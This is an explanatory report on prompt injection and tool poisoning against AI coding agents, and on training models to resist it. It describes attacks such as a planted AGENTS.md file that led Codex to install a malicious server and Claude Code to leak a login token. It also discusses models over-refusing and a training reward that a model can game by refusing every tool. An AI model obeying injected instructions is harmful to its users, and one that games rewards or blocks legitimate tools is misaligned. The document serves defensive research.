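The link between capability and vulnerability that Wang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues reported is plausible. An attack often takes several steps, such as finding a file, reading it and copying its contents into a web request, and a weak model may lose track halfway.

The best evidence that step-by-step reasoning makes agents more vulnerable to attack comes from the Qwen3 models in MCPTox, which can answer with or without it. Turning reasoning on raised the attack success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points at each of four model sizes. Since the model is otherwise the same, reasoning must be responsible for the increase.

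The evidence on model size is weaker. With reasoning on, the rate was 41.8% for the model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), 27.1% for 14 billion, 58.5% for 32 billion and 50.6% for 235 billion. Wang and colleagues point to the rise from 8 to 32 billion, but the rate fell between 8 and 14 billion and again between 32 and 235 billion.

Shaikh and Montaruli's newer figures fit no general rule. Anthropic's three newest models in the test all had rates below 2%, while its two older ones were above 12%. But Mistral Large 3 had twice the rate of its predecessor, Mistral Large 2, and a higher rate than the much smaller Ministral 3 14B.

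These results are consistent with each other if an attack has to succeed at two steps. The attack success rate is then *f* × *a*, where *f* is the chance that the model accepts the hidden instruction and *a* is the chance that it can carry the instruction out once it has accepted it. The figures below are invented.

| | Accepts the instruction (*f*) | Can carry it out (*a*) | Attack success rate |
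|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| Capable model without training against such attacks | 80% | 95% | 76% |
| Capable model with such training | 2% | 98% | 2% |

Greater capability raises *a*, which is the effect the early benchmarks detected. It doesn't necessarily raise *f*, and a capable model may be better at noticing a demand that doesn't fit the user's task. Once *a* is close to 100%, further gains in capability can't make the outcome much worse, and the outcome depends almost entirely on *f*.

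Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that the main influence is how much effort each developer has put into safety training. They didn't measure that effort, but infer its influence because neither model size nor age explains the pattern. Familiarity with published attacks could also produce the pattern. A test with clean tools would at least let researchers estimate *a*, by recording how often each model completes similar steps when they are legitimate.

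### What a low rate means in practice

Claude Fable 5's rate of 0.4% comes from 2 successful attacks in 465 cases. If the cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.1% to 1.6%. For Opus 4.8, with 8 successful attacks in 530 cases, it would run from 0.8% to 3.0%. The intervals overlap, so the test doesn't firmly establish that Fable 5 is safer than Opus 4.8.

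The real uncertainty is greater because the cases aren't independent. Each model faced the same 45 scenarios in up to twelve configurations. If the configuration made no difference, the test would amount to only 45 separate trials per model, and a perfect score in 45 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8%.

A small chance of failure also adds up over repeated exposures. If an attack succeeds with probability *r* each time an agent is exposed to a poisoned tool, independently of other exposures, the chance of at least one success in *n* exposures is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

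| Success rate per exposure | At least one success in 10 exposures | At least one success in 100 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (Claude Fable 5) | 4% | 33% |
| 1.5% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 14% | 78% |
| 12.5% (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 74% | Over 99.9% |
| 49.7% (Amazon Nova Pro) | 99.9% | Nearly certain |

An exposure here means reading a poisoned definition, and most definitions are harmless. If one server in 500 were poisoned, close to the upper limit that Kraishan's census suggests after rough corrections, a user would have to connect about 50,000 servers to encounter 100 poisoned ones, which no individual will do. The calculation matters more for a large company, and most for an attacker. A poisoned tool that reaches 10,000 users of a model with a 1.5% attack success rate would succeed against about 150 of them.

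This also assumes independence, which could overstate or understate the risk. Suppose that 1.5% of attack texts always work against a certain model and the rest never do. A user who meets the same ineffective text a hundred times is in no danger, but an attacker who has found an effective text can use it against everyone who runs that model. The second case is more worrying because attackers can test their texts in advance on the same public models.

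### An attack found on a customer's computer

Evidence from outside the benchmarks is scarce. Forever Security, which sells software that monitors AI agents, describes one case in *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026. Its software stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing a known malicious package. The agent was following instructions in a text file in the Downloads folder called AGENTS.md, the name developers use for project instructions that coding agents read when they start.

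The file looked like ordinary engineering notes, and nobody knew how it had got there. A website can save a file to the Downloads folder without the user clicking anything. Forever Security showed that a website could deliver the attack this way, but didn't establish that this had happened to the customer.

The file contained instructions for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to change its own settings. David (2026) explains in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that the change registered a new tool server, a small program that Codex would start every time it launched. The attacker didn't need to persuade the user to connect a malicious server, because Codex connected it.

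*AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Codex carried out the attack in more than 90% of attempts when the company's researchers ran the file in an isolated environment. Most of these attempts used a harmless substitute for the malicious package. The document's length and dull tone seem to have mattered, since Codex refused a short request to install a package. Benchmarks that use one or two sentences of poisoned text may therefore underestimate what a patient attacker can achieve.

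The researchers also wrote a file for Anthropic's Claude Code that presented a settings change as a company's internal gateway. The change would have sent the user's login token to a server the researchers controlled. Markovic reports that Claude complied about half the time and that the researchers found it much harder to fool than Codex. The two percentages come from different attacks, so they don't measure how much harder Claude was to fool.

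Half the time is still far more often than the rates below 2% that Shaikh and Montaruli measured for Anthropic's newest models. One likely reason is that a coding agent is supposed to follow a project's instruction file, whereas a tool definition shouldn't contain instructions about the rest of the computer. The researchers who used the instruction file could also look for an attack that worked, while Shaikh and Montaruli's 45 scenarios were fixed in advance.

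A product can follow a project's instructions about code and still require a person's approval before the agent adds a server or changes where its own requests go. Markovic notes that Claude Code normally asks for approval of such a change. Forever Security therefore concedes too much when it argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch because an agent that follows the instructions in its folder is working as designed.

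The new Codex settings applied to every project on the computer, so the attacker's program would have started again in every later session. A benchmark that ends after one task would have recorded this as a single successful attack.

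## Training models to be cautious without refusing useful tools

Approval prompts and sandboxes limit what a careless model can do. Training can make the model less careless in every host that uses it. Before a company can mark a response as right or wrong in training, it has to decide whose instructions the model should follow. OpenAI and Anthropic have published their decisions, but neither clearly says what authority a tool definition has when a third party wrote it.

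### How OpenAI and Anthropic rank instructions

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, assigns every instruction a level of authority. OpenAI's fixed rules rank highest, followed by system messages, which only OpenAI can write, then developer messages, then user messages. Tool results have no authority, so the model should treat any instructions in them as information. A user can implicitly give such instructions authority. For example, someone who asks a coding agent to add a feature usually wants it to follow the project's instruction files.

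OpenAI adds that an AGENTS.md file in the current folder deserves more trust than a file called stuff.txt in a downloads folder. The file used in the attack on Codex had the trusted name, AGENTS.md, but was in the Downloads folder. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company introduced this order of authority in September 2025 and clarified in October that a tool result can sometimes have implied authority from the user. The notes list further revisions in December 2025 and August 2026, but none to this order.

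Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) names three kinds of "principals", the parties whose instructions Claude should act on: Anthropic, operators (the companies and individuals who build products on Claude) and users. Claude should usually give them trust in that order, but the hierarchy isn't strict. Operators can't take away certain protections from users, and an operator who asks for something clearly harmful loses some of Claude's trust.

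| Source of the instruction | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The company that trains the model | Highest authority | Most trusted, though Claude may object |
| Developer or operator | Below OpenAI | Usually below Anthropic |
| User | Below the developer | Usually below the operator, with some protections |
| Tool result | None, unless someone with authority delegates it | Information, not a command |
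| Third-party tool definition | Unclear | Unclear |

The last row is unclear because both companies mostly judge an instruction by where it appears in the conversation. OpenAI expects a system or developer message to list the available tools and their documentation, and an instruction normally has the authority of the message that contains it. A stranger's tool description could therefore gain a developer's authority. It could also have no authority, because OpenAI gives none to text in quotation marks or in data formats such as JSON, and MCP definitions arrive as JSON. The answer may depend on how software lays out the definition for the model, and the user never sees that layout.

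Anthropic gives tool results, documents and search results as examples of text that Claude should treat as information rather than as instructions. The examples don't include tool definitions, which a host may put in the system prompt, where operators' instructions usually appear. Anthropic has also said it may give Claude supplementary guidance on tool integrations, which would be a natural place for a rule about tool definitions.

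The ambiguity dates from when developers wrote their own tools. *IH-Challenge*, a training project at OpenAI (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), describes the original 2024 ranking, which put tool definitions at the top, as part of the system message, and tool results at the bottom. With MCP, the same unknown third party can write both the definitions and the results.

### Why a lower rank isn't enough

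Moving third-party definitions to the bottom of the ranking would only partly help. Guo and colleagues define the ranking as a rule for narrowing down acceptable responses. The model starts with the responses that satisfy the higher-ranked sources. If some of these also satisfy the next source, the model keeps only those. If none do, it keeps the whole set and ignores the lower-ranked instruction.

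Under this rule, the model follows a low-ranked instruction whenever it can do so without breaking a higher-ranked one. In Invariant Labs' attack, the user wanted a sum, and the tool's description also included an instruction to provide a private key. An agent can do both, so the rule would allow the theft unless a higher-ranked instruction prohibited it. Poisoned descriptions often add an action like this without contradicting any other instruction.

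OpenAI's Model Spec partly avoids the problem because the model must also consider what the user would obviously want, which wouldn't include sending a private key to a calculator. A clearer rule would give a tool's definition limited authority. The model would follow the definition's directions when filling in that tool's own inputs for the user's task. It would treat anything else in the definition as information to evaluate, considering questions such as who would receive the data.

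The model would then need to know which server wrote which text. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) mentions two lines of research that could help. Wu and colleagues gave models separate internal markers for text from different levels of authority. Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark with up to 12 levels, so third-party definitions could have their own.

### Three ways to train the behaviour

The poisoned currency tool described earlier has a `note` parameter that calls for the user's invoices. If a user wants the value of 200 dollars in euros, the agent should convert the amount, leave out the invoices, and tell the user about the odd request. Developers can teach this behavior in three ways, which they often combine.

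1. With examples of correct behaviour, a person or another model writes the ideal response to many such cases. Training then makes the model more likely to produce those responses. This works quickly, but the model learns only from responses that somebody thought to write.
2. With preference pairs, each case has a better and a worse response. The better one here leaves `note` empty, and the worse one fills it with the invoices. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, minimizes −log σ(β(*g* − *b*)). Here *g* is how much training has raised the log-probability of the better response, *b* is the same figure for the worse one, β is a constant, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the gap, so training can succeed on paper by making the worse response rarer without making the better one more common.
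3. With reinforcement learning, the model acts in a simulated environment with invented invoices and a fake currency server. A program checks whether the euro figure is right and whether the invoices left the computer, and turns the answers into a score. The model tries each case several times, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

Reinforcement learning can teach a model solutions that nobody wrote down, including bad ones. If the grading program checks only whether the invoices stayed private, the model can get full marks by refusing to use any currency tool.

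### Preference training on one file server

In *MCP Safety Training*, Halloran (2025) made an early attempt to train models against the misuse of MCP tools. Halloran began with about 34,000 entries from a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Language models turned each entry into Linux commands and judged whether an agent could achieve the same result with the MCP project's file server. That left 1,150 attacks, which a model rewrote as friendly requests without alarming words. One was a request for a quick look at a program's logs because they might contain hints about credentials.

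Halloran trained on 1,035 of these requests and an equal number of harmless ones, using preference pairs. For an attack, the preferred response was a fixed refusal, and the worse response carried out the attack. For a harmless request, the preferred response used the right tools, and the worse one swapped them for their opposites, such as writing a file instead of reading it.

Each model answered every request ten times, and Halloran counted an attack as refused only if all ten answers were refusals. The best of the trained models, which had between 1 and 14 billion parameters, was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. It refused 23.8% of attacks before training and about 34% afterwards.

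A second method, RAG-Pref, involves no training and worked much better for this model. It finds similar harmful and harmless examples in the training data and adds them to the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B refused 73.4% of attacks with RAG-Pref alone and 79.8% with both methods. A larger model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 refused only 24.8% with both, even though its training had run to completion and further training barely helped.

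Llama refused in 97% of single answers, but it refused all ten times on only 79.8% of requests. If the answers were independent, all ten would be refusals 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰), which is close to the measured figure. An attacker who can try ten times would get at least one answer that isn't a refusal on about one request in five, even though a tester who asked once would report a 97% refusal rate.

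The models still accepted nearly all the harmless test requests. But Halloran's training data doesn't specify who is asking, which often determines the right answer. An administrator may have good reason to search their own logs for credentials, but a model should not act on the same request when it appears on a web page. Halloran demonstrated an attack in which Claude followed instructions from a web page containing a chili recipe, yet trained the models on requests worded as if they came from the user. Such training could teach a model to refuse its own user without making it more careful with text from other sources. In tool poisoning, the user's request is usually harmless, so models also shouldn't be trained to respond with a fixed refusal.

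### Training against an attacker that adapts

Guo and colleagues' training set, IH-Challenge, teaches models to consider where an instruction came from. Each task has a high-ranked message, such as an order to answer only "Yes" or "No", and a blank space for a lower-ranked message that tries to make the model disobey. A short program checks the answer. The tasks are deliberately easy, so that when a model fails, it is because it followed the wrong instruction and not because the task was too hard.

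During training, a second model without safety guardrails acts as the attacker and fills in the blank. It proposes a message, tries it on the current version of the model in training, and revises it based on the result, up to a fixed number of attempts. The model in training then answers the final message several times and learns from the scores. As that model improves, the attacker has to find harder messages.

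The resulting version of GPT-5-Mini followed the higher-ranked instruction in 94.1% of cases across 16 tests, up from 84.1%. It also became more resistant to instructions hidden in tool results, although the training tasks were much simpler than an agent's work. Its score rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal test, which uses attacks designed to make an agent send malicious emails, but only from 88% to 91% on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark.

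The perfect score came from attacks fixed in advance. Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to try to break the model on tasks like those in its training, with a bounty for success. They made more attempts than against the original model but succeeded on fewer tasks, 11.7% compared with 36.2%. When the researchers trained an attacking model against the finished version, the attacker's success rate rose throughout its training.

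To discourage needless refusals, one group of tasks contains harmless requests that look forbidden. For example, the high-ranked message may contain a password and state that it isn't confidential, and the model fails if it refuses to reveal the password. Guo and colleagues tested what happened without this group.

| Training tasks | Score for obeying the higher-ranked instruction | Score for avoiding needless refusals | Helpfulness score |
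|---|---|---|---|
| All groups | 94.1% | 95.0% | 77.3% |
| Without the group against needless refusals | 95.7% | 83.1% | 61.3% |

Leaving those tasks out reduced failures to obey the ranking from 5.9% to 4.3%, but more than tripled failures on the refusal tests, from 5.0% to 16.9%. A developer who measured only obedience to the ranking would therefore choose the less useful model.

The gain also seems limited to refusals like those in the training tasks. The fully trained model's score rose from 79% to 100% on a test built the same way, but fell from 91% to 90% on refusal tasks adapted from an older benchmark, TensorTrust. In ordinary conversations, its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists the lower win rate under the heading "No capability regressions", but that heading better describes the model's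 science and mathematics scores, which did not change.

### No training on tool definitions

None of the studies cited here trains a model on poisoned tool definitions. Halloran trained on requests to a file server, and Guo and colleagues trained on conflicting messages. Yan and colleagues trained VISTA-Guard, a separate model that scores the risk of a proposed call, and left the agent unchanged. AI companies may train on poisoned definitions without publishing that work, which would be one explanation for the low attack success rates against Anthropic's newest models.

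Training on the ranking could even make a model more likely to obey a poisoned tool definition. This might happen if the model learns to give more weight to system and developer messages and a host puts the definition in one of them. Researchers could easily test this hypothesis by running an existing tool-poisoning benchmark on GPT-5-Mini before and after the training.

### Building a scenario set for unfamiliar tools

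A team training a model on tool definitions would need cases that differ in more than the wording of the attack. The table gives one possible plan.

| What varies | Possible values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Field that carries the text | Main description, parameter description, title, server instructions, tool result | 5 |
| Language | English, German, Chinese, Arabic | 4 |
| Format in which the model sees the tool | JSON, Python code, plain text | 3 |
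| Servers connected | 1, 3, 10 | 3 |
| When the text appears | At first connection, when a tool search loads it, in an update after approval | 3 |

There are 540 combinations (5 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3) for a single attack on a single task. The team should vary the attacks too. Shaikh and Montaruli list 25 classes of attack, including instructions split into pieces, instructions that apply only under certain conditions, and pressure that builds over several turns. The team can drop combinations that make no sense, such as a tool result before the first call.

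Every poisoned case needs two clean versions with the same tool, request and setting. One omits the harmful instruction, and the other replaces it with a legitimate instruction in a similar tone. Without the second version, only the poisoned descriptions would contain unusual instructions, and the model could learn to refuse any tool that has one. For the currency tool, the poisoned `note` description could contain an order to include invoices, the first clean version could have no special instruction, and the second could have a firm instruction to put the rounding method there.

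Someone also has to check the pairs of malicious and safe episodes. When Yan and colleagues had two people review 1,753 machine-generated pairs, both reviewers rejected 164 of them, or about 9%. A wrongly labelled pair is worse in training than in a test, because the model learns the wrong label.

All versions of a case should go into the same set, either training or test. Otherwise the model can pass the test by remembering the tool. The team should also keep some whole servers, formats and languages out of training to test how the model handles unfamiliar ones.

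### How a missing combination can leave a weakness

With 540 combinations, two twins for each and five runs per case, a single attack needs 8,100 runs. Software testers often save effort by checking only that every pair of values occurs together at least once. Here that takes at least 20 cases, because there are 20 combinations of field and language. But with exactly 20 cases, each of those combinations occurs in only one of the three formats, so 40 of the 60 combinations of field, language and format never occur.

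A gap in the training data matters if the model learns a narrower rule than its developers intended. Suppose all the German tool descriptions in training are clean, and all the poisoned ones are in English. The model could learn the intended rule, which is to ignore demands that don't fit the user's task, or it could learn to ignore only English demands for files. It would score perfectly in training with either rule, and only a poisoned German description would show which one it had learned.

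This could explain why attacks in other languages, or on a framework that presents tools as Python code, succeeded unusually often in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests. No experiment has confirmed this explanation, and those attacks also differed in other ways. Researchers could test it by training two copies of one model on the same number of cases, leaving poisoned German tool descriptions out of one copy's training, and then trying both copies on new German attacks and harmless versions of the same descriptions.

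Training can also have gaps where its designers never thought to vary something. *Seeing Through Conflicts* points out that earlier training on instruction ranking used only text, and extends it to conflicts in which an instruction appears in an image. An agent that operates a browser from screenshots could face such an instruction as soon as it is deployed.

### Scoring three policies

How a team scores these cases determines what it rewards. The invented results below are for 100 poisoned cases and a clean version of each. The third policy makes a few mistakes, as any real model would.

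| | Obey everything | Refuse everything | Ignore the bad instruction and finish the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned: attack succeeds | 100 | 0 | 4 |
| Poisoned: task finished safely | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Poisoned: refused | 0 | 100 | 6 |
| Clean: task finished | 100 | 0 | 97 |
| Clean: refused | 0 | 100 | 3 |
| **Attack success rate** | 100% | 0% | 4% |
| **Tasks finished safely, of 200** | 100 | 0 | 187 |
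| **TRUST-BENCH score** | 0 | 0 | 87.5 |

Refusing everything gives a model the best possible attack success rate, so using this rate alone as the reward in reinforcement learning would push the model towards refusing everything. Counting safely finished tasks avoids this problem, but it ranks a model that falls for every attack above one that refuses everything. This measure could be a poor choice for an agent with access to a bank account.

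The last row uses the TRUST-BENCH formula, which penalises both errors. Yan and colleagues set its weights by assuming how harmful each error is. When they varied the relative penalty for accepting a malicious call from 0.5 to 3, the main ranking of the systems in their study stayed the same.

A set with equal numbers of poisoned and clean cases is convenient for training but unrepresentative of daily use. Suppose one tool in 1,000 is poisoned, a successful attack does harm *H*, and refusing a good tool does harm *C*. Per 1,000 tools, obeying everything does harm *H*, the third policy does about 0.04*H* + 30*C*, and refusing everything does 999*C*. The third policy does the least harm when an attack is between about 31 and 24,000 times as harmful as a needless refusal. Below that range, the agent should obey everything, and above it the agent shouldn't use unfamiliar tools at all.

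### Whether caution carries over to new tools

A model will always meet tools that weren't in its training data, so it matters how well the training transfers to new ones. Guo and colleagues' results are encouraging, since exercises as simple as answering "Yes" or "No" made a model better at resisting attacks in tool results. Halloran's results are less informative about transfer, because every training and test request involved the same file server.

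VISTA-Guard's score fell from 84.2 to 56.9 when Yan and colleagues tested it on kinds of tools that it hadn't seen in training, entirely because it refused more harmless calls. If agents also stay cautious with new tools but get worse at recognising safe calls, their attack success rate on those tools would be reassuringly low, but users would lose access to many of them.

None of these studies trains a model on MCP tools and then tests it on tools connected another way, or the reverse. The format in which the model sees a tool may matter more than the protocol's name, because the host converts every definition into text before the model reads it.

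### Retesting when an agent gains a new kind of tool

A new kind of tool can make an old weakness more serious. If an agent that could only read files and convert currencies gains a payment tool, a poisoned currency description that once did little harm could now redirect money. A developer can check for this in four steps:

1. Run the existing cases several times on the current agent, and save the results for each case.
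2. Add the payment tool with an honest definition, and run the same cases again. Any difference then comes from the tool's presence or from chance.
3. Add cases with poisoned text in the payment tool's definition, and cases in which another tool's text tries to misuse the payment tool. Give each one clean twins, including ordinary payments that the agent should make.
4. Compare successful attacks, finished tasks and refusals separately, since a fall in one error can hide a rise in another.

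Small test sets often miss small changes in an agent's failure rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4%, a developer would need about 1,100 independent cases for each version of the agent. With fewer cases, reading the records of individual failures is better than comparing percentages.

### Relying on training when models change

The best argument for training is that it works in any framework that uses the model. Shaikh and Montaruli found no deliberate check on tool descriptions in any of the frameworks they audited, so many agents have little protection besides the model's own judgement. A trained model can also consider what an instruction means for the user's task, which a search for suspicious words can't do, and can finish the task without following the instruction. In Guo and colleagues' tests, several added safeguards, such as repeating the higher-ranked instruction,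 helped the original model, but the trained model gained little from them and lost more of its general ability.

A company can change its model at any time, often for reasons unrelated to how the model treats tools. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to o4-mini less than a week after releasing it, because monitoring software had detected more flagged content. The update was meant to improve the length of the model's responses. In January 2026, OpenAI accidentally reduced how long GPT-5.2 thinks at one setting, and didn't correct it until 4 February. Neither incident involved tool poisoning, but changing how long a model thinks could plausibly affect its vulnerability to such attacks, since turning on step-by-step reasoning made the Qwen3 models in MCPTox much more vulnerable.

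Users may not get a choice about such changes. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models. A user can therefore pin a tool's definition and still have a different model read it the next day. Developers who use OpenAI's API have more control, because it kept several models that were retired from ChatGPT. They can stay on one version while they run their poisoned and clean cases on its successor, and switch once they have compared the results.

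An update can also improve a model, as the gap between Anthropic's older and newer models suggests, so staying on an old version indefinitely isn't safe either. Training doesn't remove the need for controls outside the model. After GPT-5-Mini was trained, adding a second copy of the model to check its answers cut the paid human attackers' success rate from 11.7% to 7.1% of tasks. But a second copy may share the first one's weaknesses and change in the same update. A sandbox or a limit on outgoing data doesn't depend on the model's version, so it still caps the damage if an update makes the agent less careful and nobody has retested it yet.
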